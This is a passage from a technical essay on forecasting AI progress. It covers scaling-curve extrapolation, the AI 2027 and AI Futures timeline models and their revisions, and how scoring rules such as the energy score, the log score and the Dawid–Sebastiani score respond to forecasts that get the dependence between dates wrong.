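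The choice of curve family creates a different kind of dependence. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the modelling behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses three families. Each doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the last in the exponential family, 10% less time in the superexponential family, and 10% more in the subexponential family. The table shows the 80% time horizon in each family, using the forecast's starting values of 15 minutes in March 2025 and 4.5 months for the first doubling. It leaves out any acceleration from AI doing AI research.

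| Date | Subexponential | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.4 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| March 2027 | 5.6 hours | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| March 2028 | 18 hours | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |

After a year the families are so close that scatter can easily hide the difference between them. The April 2026 record of 1.5 hours was slightly below all three curves and closest to the slowest, but the Mythos preview's 3.1 hours in May was above all three and closest to the fastest. A forecaster who is unsure which family is right will probably learn little about it from the first year, although by the third year the family matters more than anything else.

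Finally, future inputs such as computing power and research staff are uncertain. If their growth varies independently from year to year, the errors accumulate. The correlation between the total errors is then 0.89 for years 4 and 5 but only 0.45 for years 1 and 5. If a chip shortage lasts for years, the errors in different years are more strongly correlated, more like those from an uncertain growth rate.

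### Extrapolating a scaling curve

Scaling curves usually describe a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text. A common form is a power law with a floor:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

C is the training computation, E is the floor that no amount of computation can get below, and A and α determine how quickly the loss approaches it. A more detailed version separates the number of model parameters, N, from the amount of training data, D:

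L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses this version to compare models fairly. Developers often train a small model on extra data to make it cheaper to run, which takes more training computation than is needed to reach the same loss. The formula converts each model's training computation into the minimum needed to reach its loss.

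The floor is hard to estimate from small models. Suppose training runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation have losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.35. The curve through these points has a floor of 1.93. If the third loss were 2.33 instead, the floor would be 1.77. The two curves differ by only 0.02 at 100 units, but at a million units they give losses of 2.00 and 1.89, a difference of 0.11.

Bayesian extrapolation keeps both curves as possibilities. It starts with a prior distribution over E, A and α, gives more weight to combinations that fit the observed losses better, and draws curves from the resulting distribution. Suppose only those two curves are possible, they are initially equally likely, and measurements have a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 0.02. A third loss of 2.35 raises the probability of the first curve to 62%. The forecast at a million units is then a 62% chance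 of about 2.00 and a 38% chance of about 1.89. If a later run with 1,000 units has a loss of 2.15, the probability of the second curve rises to 87%.

A real calculation allows for a continuous range of floors. When all the data come from far above the floor, the prior strongly influences the extrapolation, so the forecaster should report how much the result changes with a different prior.

A natural way to test a scaling curve's 90% intervals is to fit the curve without the largest models and count how often the intervals contain those models' results. The forecast errors for these models are correlated, because if the estimated floor is too high, the forecasts will probably all be too high. Ten held-out models on one curve are therefore closer to one test than to ten, and a convincing check needs many separate curves. Even good intervals for loss wouldn't be enough to forecast capability,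 because converting loss into a benchmark score requires another uncertain curve.

### Adding a forecast of computing power

A scaling curve gives a forecast conditional on computation: if developers use this much, performance will be about that. Averaging over a forecast of computation gives a forecast for a date t:

P( M(t) ≤ x ) = ∫ P( M ≤ x | C ) pₜ(C) dC

Here pₜ(C) is the probability density for the computation available at t. To get whole paths, a program draws one path for computation and one scaling curve, then reads the performance at each date off that curve. Drawing a new scaling curve for each date would give the same fan chart but lose most of the dependence between dates. The program also needs a path for improvements in methods. Many forecasters combine computation and methods into *effective compute*, training computation multiplied by the gain from better methods.

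Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1 to the log-odds of success on a benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose also that effective compute will grow by 1.8 factors of ten over three years, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the growth were known to be exactly 1.8, the forecast gain in log-odds would have a standard deviation of 0.36. Uncertainty about growth raises it to 0.71.

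Keeping the two forecasts separate lets a scorer find out which one was wrong. Once the outcome is known, the scorer can put the actual computation into the scaling curve and see what it would have predicted. This requires someone to publish that figure. Pimpale and colleagues forecast from release dates instead, partly because, they note, developers no longer publish it for most frontier models.

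The simple version also assumes that computation and the scaling curve are independent, which may not be true because better AI attracts more investment. Epoch AI's GATE model includes this feedback. Investment buys computation, which leads to automation, which increases the output available for further investment. In such a model, a favourable scaling curve also leads to more computation, which makes the fast paths even faster.

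The same approach can forecast a milestone. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an older project, gives a distribution for the effective computation required for transformative AI. It then adjusts the distribution because the largest training run at the time, with about 10²⁵ operations, had not produced transformative AI. Combining this distribution with a forecast of computation gives a date when computation reaches the required level.

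### From release dates to benchmark scores

Pimpale and colleagues tested six simpler forecasting approaches on past benchmark results. Two predict a benchmark score directly, using an S-curve in either training computation or release date. The other four first use a straight line to predict one of two general measures of ability, then convert that into a benchmark score with an S-curve. One measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two AI models' answers and pick the better one. The other, PC-1, is the combination of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between AI models.

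The test used 38 models and six benchmarks. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups of similar size, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each approach to all the earlier groups. They counted errors only for frontier models, those that scored higher than any earlier model (or, in the approaches based on computation, higher than any model trained with less computation). The table gives root-mean-square errors, where 0.10 is ten percentage points.

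| Intermediate measure | From computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The release date predicted well here because the test covered only frontier models. In another test of all models, it was the worst of the four predictors, with an error of 0.146. This makes sense, since companies release small, weak models all the time but the frontier moves fairly steadily.

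The two-step and one-step methods both give an ordinary S-curve in the release date. If the Elo rating is linear in time and the log-odds of the score are linear in the Elo rating, then the log-odds are also linear in time. The two-step method's advantage probably comes from the data, because it can use every model to estimate how Elo relates to the score, while the one-step method uses only the few frontier models.

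The results are a weak guide to long-range forecasts. Some test periods were as short as two months, and each included few frontier models. The test also measured only the errors of single best guesses, so it can't show whether ranges around them would have been wide enough.

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast from release date to Elo to benchmark. They used Elo even though PC-1 had done slightly better, because nearly every frontier model had an Elo rating and many lacked the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires. One target was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They ran 17 models on it with a deliberately simple set of tools, and also collected the best results that others had achieved with more elaborate ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple tools and 62% with the best public ones.

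The forecast for January 2026 was 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best ones. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary of the work, adds that some of the researchers thought these estimates were too conservative because the forecast did not include the gains from letting models reason for longer.

The higher forecast was somewhat too high. According to Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 reached 79.2% in late November 2025. If that was still the record in January, the forecast was off by about eight points, or a few months of progress at the forecast's rate. That is close to the typical error in the backtest, and fairly good for a forecast made almost a year ahead. The record can't be used to check the 54% forecast, which needs a separate test with the same simple tools.

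The forecast also gave ranges for when scores would reach certain levels. To produce them, the researchers refitted the curves to 10,000 bootstrap samples.

| Target | Central date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, best tools | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| 90% on Cybench (cybersecurity), best tools | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| Expert level on RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

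RE-Bench has the widest range, partly because METR had supplied scores for only eight models. But all these ranges come from refitting the same family of curves to resampled data. For the first two benchmarks, every curve had a ceiling of 100%. If some of a benchmark's problems are faulty and no correct solution can pass, the real ceiling is lower, and resampling will not reveal it.

### Simulating the way to a superhuman coder

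Extrapolations over many years have to account for AI speeding up its own development. The AI 2027 timelines model forecasts when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

In the simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods, each simulation run draws a doubling time, with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. The run also draws a curve family, which Lifland made 45% likely to be exponential, 45% superexponential and 10% subexponential, while Jurkovic chose 50%, 40% and 10%. Finally, the run draws the 80% time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median was 10 years of human work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months. As the simulated AI improves, research speeds up, so the remaining progress takes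 less time.

The second method starts from the date when AI does about as well as the best human experts on RE-Bench, then adds the time needed to overcome further obstacles, such as large codebases and vague instructions. The times drawn for these obstacles are positively correlated, because if one turns out to be hard, the others probably will too.

Both authors' medians from the simpler method were in 2027. In June 2025, titotal argued that the assumed curves largely determined this result. With superexponential growth, the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite. If the first takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total is

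T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / 0.1 = 10T

With T = 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028, even without any acceleration from AI research. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes gives the same date.

titotal also fitted METR's data with two curves, each with three adjustable parameters. The fits were almost equally good, but one curve became infinite by 2030 while the other had reached only a few months. Other plausible curves put superhuman coders less than a year away, or never.

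*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025) says that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This answers the nanosecond example. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the doubling time is 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes, the first doubling must take about 16 years. The horizon then becomes infinite about 163 years after it was 15 nanoseconds.

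They also defended the superexponential family and said they should have given it more than 45%. An AI that is better than people at every task, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build one, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so going from a 1,000-year horizon to a 2,000-year one should require less new ability than going from one minute to two.

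These arguments make superexponential growth plausible at some point, but they don't establish that it starts at a 15-minute horizon or that each doubling takes 10% less time. Lifland's intuition was that the growth would become substantially superexponential at horizons between weeks and months. For the next model, Lifland lowered the median reduction from 10% to 8%. With the same starting values, that change would increase the time until the horizon becomes infinite from 45 months to 56.

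The authors and titotal disagreed little about the range of possible futures. The authors liked titotal's demonstration that many curves fit the data and said it would have suited their own blog. The probabilities assigned to the families of curves are mostly personal judgements, and running a simulation thousands of times doesn't make them more certain.

Assumptions other than the curve family also mattered. A bug had made AI speed up research too early. Halfway to a superhuman coder, progress was 3.06 times as fast as without AI, instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing the bug delayed the median by about nine months. All the corrections together, including some suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. In an earlier revision in May 2025, a better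 treatment of diminishing returns to research had added 13 months to the median, and changing when superexponential growth could begin had added five.

### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the older model at the end of December 2025 and simulates the causes of progress in more detail. Each run samples its parameters and then simulates forward in time. Computing power and researchers produce better methods, which raise effective compute. Higher effective compute lets AI do more of the coding and choose better experiments, which speeds up further improvements in methods. The model uses the time-horizon trend only to estimate how much effective compute is needed to fully automate coding.

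Progress in a run can slow down when computing power grows more slowly, or speed up when AI takes over research. Early gains also make later progress faster, so the milestone dates are correlated. In some runs, superintelligence follows within months of full automation of AI research, while in others progress stalls until developers get more computing power.

The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, mainly because AI speeds up research less before that point in the new model. The forecasts have since shifted towards earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

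In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers as alternatives to the time horizon. They acknowledged that it was unclear what time horizon full automation requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also wrote that disagreement about superexponential growth could lead to "vastly different predictions". They thereby conceded a good part of titotal's point, although their own forecasts changed little.

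A much larger revision followed on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

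They then kept only the simulated trajectories that matched the new estimate, which would not have been possible with only a fan chart. The median date in those trajectories for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median date was later, because the speed-up in the remaining trajectories grew more slowly than in most of those that matched only the November estimate.

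Filtering is the right way to update if the model is right. But an outcome that the model gave less than a 4% probability casts doubt on the model, and the filtered forecast then relies on a small, unusual group of runs that nobody had much reason to check before. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations of the model's failure but reached no strong conclusions. They also used simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They all now expect AI to be able to replace the researchers in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown.

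### Scoring the published forecasts

None of these forecasts was published as a joint distribution ready to score. Pimpale and colleagues gave central curves and separate distributions for crossing dates. The AI 2027 model's results were medians, ranges and charts for the arrival of a superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project's updates also give mainly milestone dates.

The programs do contain the joint distributions, and the code for Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts and for the AI 2027 model is public. A scorer could run the code as it stood on the day of the forecast and save the paths. Any bugs would have to stay in, because that version produced the published forecast.

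Effective compute can't be observed directly, so each path would also have to be converted into a time horizon or a benchmark score, with realistic scatter added for individual models. Pimpale and colleagues' bootstrap curves need scatter too. If the scorer has to choose how much scatter to add, the score partly reflects the scorer's judgement.

Another problem is that adjusting a model's results by hand can change the distribution of one date without specifying what happens on the paths. In December 2025, Lifland's version of the AI Futures Model gave a median of late 2030 for full automation of coding, but Lifland's final forecast was mid-2032, to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of data. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead instead reweighted the simulated runs to match an adjusted distribution for this milestone. This keeps each path intact, and a forecaster could publish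 the runs and their weights for others to score.

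## The energy score and its weak response to dependence

The *energy score*, which extends the CRPS from one number to several, is the usual rule for comparing a forecast's saved paths, as whole paths, with the observed curve. It is strictly proper, so it rewards the right dependence between dates, but only slightly.

### Distances between curves

To find the distance between two curves, take the gap between them at each date, square the gaps, add them up and take the square root. Let X and X′ be two independent random paths from the forecast F, and let y be the observed curve. The energy score is

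ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

where ‖ ‖ is the distance and E is an average over the forecast's paths. The first term is the average distance from the forecast's paths to the outcome. On its own it would reward forecasters for submitting a single best guess. The second term gives credit for spread, equal to half the average distance between two of the forecast's own paths. With only one date, the formula is the CRPS.

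Suppose a forecast consists of two equally likely paths, with levels of (1, 2) and (4, 6) doublings on two dates, and the outcome is (4, 2). The paths are 3 and 4 doublings away from the outcome, or 3.5 on average. They are 5 apart, but two random draws from the forecast give the same path half of the time, so the average distance between draws is 2.5. The score subtracts half that distance from the average distance to the outcome, which gives 3.5 − 1.25 = 2.25. Swapping the two levels on the second date gives the paths (1, 6) and (4, 2). The forecast for each date is unchanged, but one path now matches the outcome exactly, and the score falls to 1.25.

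Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, state that the energy score is strictly proper when the distances are raised to a power β strictly between 0 and 2 and the average of ‖X‖^β is finite. Most people use β = 1. At β = 2, the spread cancels out and the score is the squared distance from the forecast's mean path to the outcome, so only the mean matters.

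AI forecasts can fail to meet the requirement of a finite average. In the superexponential runs of the AI 2027 model, the time horizon becomes infinite on a definite date, which makes some distances infinite. An organiser could solve this by capping the scale, for example by treating all horizons above 1,000 years as equal.

### Two wrong forecasts

In this example, the standardized capability levels on two dates are each normally distributed, and their correlation is 0.9. Forecast P gets both marginal distributions right but treats the levels as independent. Forecast Q has the right correlation and spread but is one standard deviation too high on both dates.

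A perfect forecast has an expected energy score of about 0.83. P's is higher by 0.04, or 4%, and Q's is higher by 0.38, or 46%. The excess over the best possible score is

E‖X − Y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖ − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from the truth. The first two terms are the forecast's expected score. The third is the expected score of a perfect forecast, for which X and Y have the same distribution. For P the three terms are 1.749, 0.886 and 0.827, which leaves 0.036. For Q they are 2.032, 0.827 and 0.827, which leaves 0.378.

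P's penalty is small because the errors in the first two terms of its score nearly cancel. Its paths often go up on one date and down on the other, so they are further from the outcome on average. But they are also further from each other, which improves P's score.

A forecast that gets the dependence exactly right but is 0.3 standard deviations too high on both dates has about the same expected score as P. If the standard deviation is one doubling, that error overstates the time horizon by 23%. So a competitor who knew exactly how progress in 2027 relates to progress in 2028 could lose that whole advantage by setting the medians slightly too high.

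### Small penalties and detectable ones

Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, drew attention to this weakness. They simulated 1,000 outcomes of two normally distributed quantities and scored a correct forecast and a wrong one, each represented by 1,000 random draws. They reported the *relative change*, the percentage by which the wrong forecast's average score exceeded the correct one's. Errors in the mean had a large effect, but errors in the correlation had very little. When the true correlation was 0.8, a forecast of independence raised the score by less than 4%, and a forecast of 0.4 raised it by less than 2%.

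Pinson and Tastu also derived the result for an extreme case, in which the quantities move together perfectly and the forecast treats them as independent. The score rises by 7.4% with two quantities. The increase is larger with more quantities but levels off below 15%, so asking for more dates doesn't solve the problem. The score also rose more steeply when a forecast overstated the correlation than when it understated it, which they note weakens the incentive to move away from independence.

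Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, objected that relative change is the wrong measure. Adding 10 to every energy score would shrink P's penalty from 4% to 0.3% without changing the absolute difference between the scores. Ziel and Berk instead used the *Diebold–Mariano test*, which divides the average difference between two forecasts' scores by its standard error. A small difference can be statistically significant under this test if it is consistent.

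Ziel and Berk repeated Pinson and Tastu's experiment with 512 outcomes and 16,384 draws per forecast. When the true correlation was zero, the energy score gave a test statistic of about 4 or more if the forecast correlation was 0.4 or higher, or −0.5 or lower. (A statistic of about 2 is the usual threshold for significance.) A score designed for normal distributions did only slightly better, reaching 4 at 0.4 and −0.4. Ziel and Berk also tested a score they had constructed to be more sensitive to dependence. In one case it rose by 12% where the energy score rose by 5%, yet its test statistics were generally lower, which shows that relative change can be misleading.

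P and Q illustrate this point. P scores slightly worse than a perfect forecast on most outcomes. The difference averages 0.036, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Q's difference averages 0.378, but its standard deviation is about 0.75 because Q scores better than a perfect forecast whenever the outcome is high enough. The average difference reaches two standard errors after about five independent curves for P and about 16 for Q. By this standard, P's error is easier to detect with the energy score than Q's, even though P's average difference is only about a tenth as large.

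Alexander and colleagues ran a more realistic comparison. They fitted eight forecasting models to daily exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, using eight series of each. They treated each model in turn as the truth and used it to generate 5,000 outcomes for each forecast date. They scored all eight models against these outcomes with the energy score and with three versions of the variogram score, which compares pairs of values.

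Averaged over the eight models, the energy score was 1.23 times the true model's score, compared with 2.79 times for the best version of the variogram score. When one of the models was the truth, a wrong model got a better energy score than the true one on 39–42% of single outcomes, compared with 31–32% for that variogram score. The energy score was also more likely to rank the models wrongly when the researchers used only 100 outcomes.

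This supports Pinson and Tastu's doubts about the energy score, but it also supports Ziel and Berk's doubts about relative change. A different version of the variogram score had by far the highest average ratio, 78, but gave wrong models the better score on 50–54% of single outcomes. Since the eight models differed in their marginal distributions as well as their dependence, the study can't show how much of the energy score's weakness comes from dependence alone.

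In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023), Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues tested the energy score and four other common scoring rules on 19 kinds of forecasting error. For each error, they calculated how reliably each rule could distinguish the wrong forecast from the true distribution with a limited number of outcomes and samples. The rules were generally unable to detect some basic errors. Propriety concerns expected scores, so it doesn't guarantee that a rule will detect an error from a small number of outcomes.

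Ziel and Berk show that the energy score can detect wrong dependence when there are hundreds of outcomes and the forecasts are otherwise correct. Pinson and Tastu show that the penalty for wrong dependence is small compared with the penalties for other errors. The second finding matters more for AI forecasts. Ziel and Berk's statistic was 4, and reaching even 2 would take 128 independent outcomes, but there are not that many independent histories of AI progress. AI forecasters also disagree about the level by much more than 0.3 standard deviations, so differences in level will usually determine who gets the better energy score.

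### How many paths to collect

Scorers rarely have an exact distribution over curves. With M sample paths X₁ … X_M, the standard estimate replaces both averages with sample averages:

ES = (1/M) Σ ‖Xᵢ − y‖ − (1/(2M²)) Σ Σ ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖

The double sum includes each path paired with itself, at a distance of zero. These zeros make the forecast look less spread out than the distribution it came from, so the score is too high by E‖X − X′‖/(2M) on average. In the two-date example, a perfect forecast with ten paths would have an expected score of 0.91 instead of 0.83. P with 100 paths would have 0.87, so it would beat the perfect forecast only because it had more paths.

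The *fair* energy score corrects this by averaging only over pairs of different paths. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, replace 2M² with 2M(M − 1). The expected score is then the same for any number of random paths. This makes forecasts with different numbers of samples comparable (*Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching*, 2026).

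However, the fair version is only safe if the paths are random draws. Lang and colleagues describe a flaw in the fair CRPS, which the fair energy score shares. If all paths but one match the outcome exactly, the last path can be anywhere without affecting the score. Forecasters who choose their own paths could exploit the correction much more directly by submitting just two, one absurdly high on every date and the other absurdly low. Their average distance to the outcome would be almost exactly half the distance between them, so the fair score would be close to zero whatever happened. If forecasters submit a program, the organiser can draw the paths from it and use the fair score. For hand-drawn curves, such as dynomight's 50 lines, the standard formula is better, with everyone submitting the same number of curves.

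The fair score removes the bias but not the random noise from sampling. The estimate that five curves are enough to detect P's error assumed exact scores. If P and the perfect forecast each consist of 100 random paths, sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.11 to each comparison, and detecting the error takes about 40 curves. In a simulation with three dates, Ziel and Berk similarly found that 16 paths were far too few for most of the wrong forecasts they tested. Three of these forecasts needed about 1,000 paths for stable results, and even 16,384 may not have been enough for two others.

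A thousand paths have 499,500 different pairs. Measuring the distance for every pair is manageable for a few curves but slow when a scorer has to repeat the calculation many times. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) instead draws two independent batches of paths, pairs the first path in one batch with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on, and measures only the distances within those pairs. This is faster and the estimate is still unbiased, though it is usually noisier for the same number of paths.

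### Can a good CRPS and a poor energy score reveal wrong dependence?

Perez-Diaz and colleagues propose using the CRPS and the energy score together as a diagnostic. If a forecast has a low CRPS on each date but a high energy score, they conclude that its marginal distributions are accurate and its dependence is wrong. This sounds reasonable, but they give no threshold for a high energy score.

The diagnostic should catch forecasts like P, which has the best possible expected CRPS on both dates and an expected energy score of 0.863. A scorer can't tell from that score alone that anything is wrong, because the best possible expected score depends on the true correlation between the dates, which the scorer doesn't know. It would be 0.886 if the dates were independent, which would make P's score look excellent, and 0.798 if they were perfectly correlated.

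Small errors in the marginal distributions are also hard to distinguish from errors in dependence. The forecast that is 0.3 standard deviations too high has about the same energy score as P, and its CRPS is only about 5% above the best possible. To attribute P's energy score to dependence, the scorer would have to rule out a 5% error in CRPS, which is hard with a handful of outcomes.

The diagnostic works better as a comparison between forecasts with the same marginal distributions. Ziel and Berk give an example with monthly numbers of airline passengers. They used a simple statistical model to forecast 12 months at a time, then changed only the dependence between the random errors in different months. The average CRPS hardly changed, from 28.28 to 28.32, while the energy score rose from 120.8 to 197.3. The direction fits the diagnostic. But the 63% increase is far larger than any in Pinson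 and Tastu's calculations, the change in dependence was extreme, and there were only 19 overlapping forecast periods, so a typical error in dependence would probably be much harder to detect.

A scorer can make the same comparison with any set of sample paths by shuffling the values at each date across the paths, which removes only the dependence. If the shuffled paths consistently get a better energy score than the originals, the forecaster's view of dependence was worse than assuming independence. The gap will usually be small even for a good forecaster. Choi and colleagues gained less than 3% from autoregressive pairing, which is modest but not trivial, given how little the energy score can improve when dependence is modelled well.

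### Dates with a large spread

The energy score squares the gaps before adding them, so the dates with the largest gaps contribute most to the distance. Forecasters A and B from earlier have standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3 doublings in years 1, 2 and 3. When the outcome is consistent with their forecasts, the expected squared gaps are in the ratio 1:4:9, so year 3 accounts for 64% of the squared distance and year 1 for 7%. If the gaps were measured in hours instead, and the time horizon grew tenfold each year with the same percentage uncertainty, year 3 would account for 99%.

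Unequal spreads also make the score even less sensitive to dependence, because it is then closer to the CRPS for the last date alone. If the second date in the P example has three times the standard deviation of the first, ignoring the correlation of 0.9 raises the expected score by 2.3% instead of 4.3%.

The obvious remedy is to divide the gap at each date by a typical spread for that date before calculating distances. Lang and colleagues do something similar for weather maps, giving each location a fixed weight in the distance. The score stays strictly proper as long as every date has a positive weight and the weights are the same for everyone. If the weights depended on a forecaster's own stated spread, someone could cut their expected score by more than half by giving very wide ranges, since all the gaps would then look small. An organiser could take the spreads from a simple reference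 forecast and publish them before the competition starts.

Equal weights may be the wrong choice, because they make next year's level count as much as the level in five years, even though next year's may be easy to forecast and of little interest. Rescaling can't raise the energy score's sensitivity to dependence above Pinson and Tastu's limits, which already assume equal spreads. In the example, it only restores the original 4.3%.

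Ziel and Berk go further and convert every level to its rank before calculating the energy score, which leaves only the dependence to score. The outcome's rank should come from the true marginal distribution, but nobody knows that distribution. If the scorer uses each forecaster's own distribution instead, a forecast with too wide a range puts most outcomes near the middle rank and can score better than the true distribution. Ziel and Berk correct the ranks by comparing them across many forecast periods, which isn't possible with a single AI trajectory.

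## Scores that react more strongly to dependence

The energy score penalizes forecast Q, which is one standard deviation too high on both dates, ten times as much as forecast P, which treats the two dates as independent when their correlation is 0.9. The log score penalizes P more than Q, and the variogram score does not penalize Q's mistake at all.

### The joint log score

For a whole curve, the log score uses the forecast's joint density f:

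LogS(F, y) = −log f(y₁, …, y_H)

The logarithmic score is strictly proper for forecasts that have a density. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*. P's expected score is −½ log(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.83 nats worse than a perfect forecast's, and Q's is 1/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.53 nats worse. Ignoring the dependence is now the more serious mistake. A gap of 0.83 nats means the true density at the outcome is typically 2.3 times P's density there.

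Any joint density is a product of densities for one date at a time, each given the dates before it:

f(y₁, …, y_H) = f(y₁) · f(y₂ | y₁) · … · f(y_H | y₁, …, y_{H−1})

The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

LogS(F, y) = −log f(y₁) − log f(y₂ | y₁) − … − log f(y_H | y₁, …, y_{H−1})

Each term is the ordinary log score for one date, given all the earlier results. The total is therefore the score a forecaster would get by forecasting one date at a time and updating after each result, as long as the updates use only results from the curve itself. The joint log score thus rewards good updating without requiring revised forecasts.

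P loses nothing on the first date, because its forecast for that date is perfect. Its entire loss of 0.83 nats comes from the second date, where the correct forecast given the first result has a standard deviation of only 0.44, but P's stays at 1. Q loses 0.50 nats on the first date. Because Q has the right correlation, updating on the first result corrects most of its error. Its forecast for the second date is then only 0.1 too high, and it loses another 0.03 nats.

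Adding up separate scores for each year gave forecasters A and B the same total for the levels 3, 6 and 9 as for 3, 2 and 9. The joint log score distinguishes these cases. It can't be applied to A, who is certain of the whole curve after one result and therefore has no joint density. But suppose forecaster C has the same fan chart and a first-order autoregressive dependence, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring years. C scores 2.6 nats better than B if the levels are 3, 6 and 9, and 16.3 nats worse if they are 3, 2 and 9.

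The rule's main weakness is that one near-zero density can decide a contest, as the size of the second number suggests. Suppose two forecasters always agree on the most likely next level, but one gives it a standard deviation of 0.1 doublings and the other 0.5. Each time the result is exactly as expected, the more confident forecaster gains 1.6 nats on the other. If one result is a full doubling away, that forecaster loses 46 nats to the other, more than 28 exact results can make up for. The record 80% time horizon made a jump of this size in May 2026.

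Forecasters can protect themselves from very bad scores by giving 5% of their probability to a very broad distribution over curves. This lowers their score by at most 0.05 nats and guarantees that it is no more than 3 nats worse than the broad distribution's. Forecasters should do this themselves, because if the organiser mixes in the broad distribution after they submit, they can gain by exaggerating their confidence to offset it.

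Smoothing sample paths into a density is also much harder for whole curves than for a single date. Ziel and Berk warn that the approximation gets worse with more dimensions. If the dates are independent and the outcome is at the median on every date, 38% of paths are within half a standard deviation of the outcome on any one date, but only about one in 100,000 is that close on all twelve. A sample of a thousand paths would probably include none. Dependence between dates makes close paths more common but doesn't remove the difficulty.

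The chain of updates can avoid this problem. If forecasters submit a program that takes the results so far and returns a density for the next date, the organiser can feed in the real results one at a time and add up the exact log scores.

A record curve may stay flat between two dates, so forecasters should state both the probability that it does and a density for the new value if it rises. A forecaster who submits only a density gets an infinitely bad score the first time the record doesn't change.

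### Using only means and covariances

The Dawid–Sebastiani score avoids the need for a density by using only the forecast's mean path μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance at each date and the covariance between each pair of dates:

DSS(F, y) = log det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

The first term penalises spread-out forecasts. The second term is the squared distance from the mean path to the outcome, adjusted for the forecast's spread and correlations. For a normal distribution, the score is twice the log score minus a constant, so P loses 1.66 and Q loses 1.05.

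A scorer can estimate μ and Σ from sample paths, but needs more paths than dates for Σ to have an inverse, and in practice many more. With twelve dates, a perfect normal forecast should average 12 points if log det Σ is zero. The same forecast would average about 34 if μ and Σ were estimated from only 20 random paths, about 15 with 50 paths, and about 12.1 with 1,000. A person who draws curves by hand would be at a serious disadvantage against a computer model, because they can supply far fewer paths.

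The Dawid–Sebastiani score is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast with the right means and covariances gets the best expected score. Someone who correctly expects AI progress either to take off or to stall, with little chance of anything in between, gets the same expected score as someone who submits a single bell-shaped distribution with the same mean and covariance. Ziel and Berk simulated an example with three dates, one of which, chosen at random, had a spike of five standard deviations. The Dawid–Sebastiani score can't distinguish the true model from a normal forecast with matching means and covariances, while the energy score distinguished it from all seven alternatives.

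Extreme dependence can also make the Dawid–Sebastiani score enormous, much as a near-zero density does to the log score. In Ziel and Berk's airline example, making the monthly errors move exactly together raised the energy score by 63% but raised the Dawid–Sebastiani score from 96 to about 684,000.

### Comparing the gaps between dates

The variogram score looks at how far apart the levels on each pair of dates are:

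VS(F, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ )²

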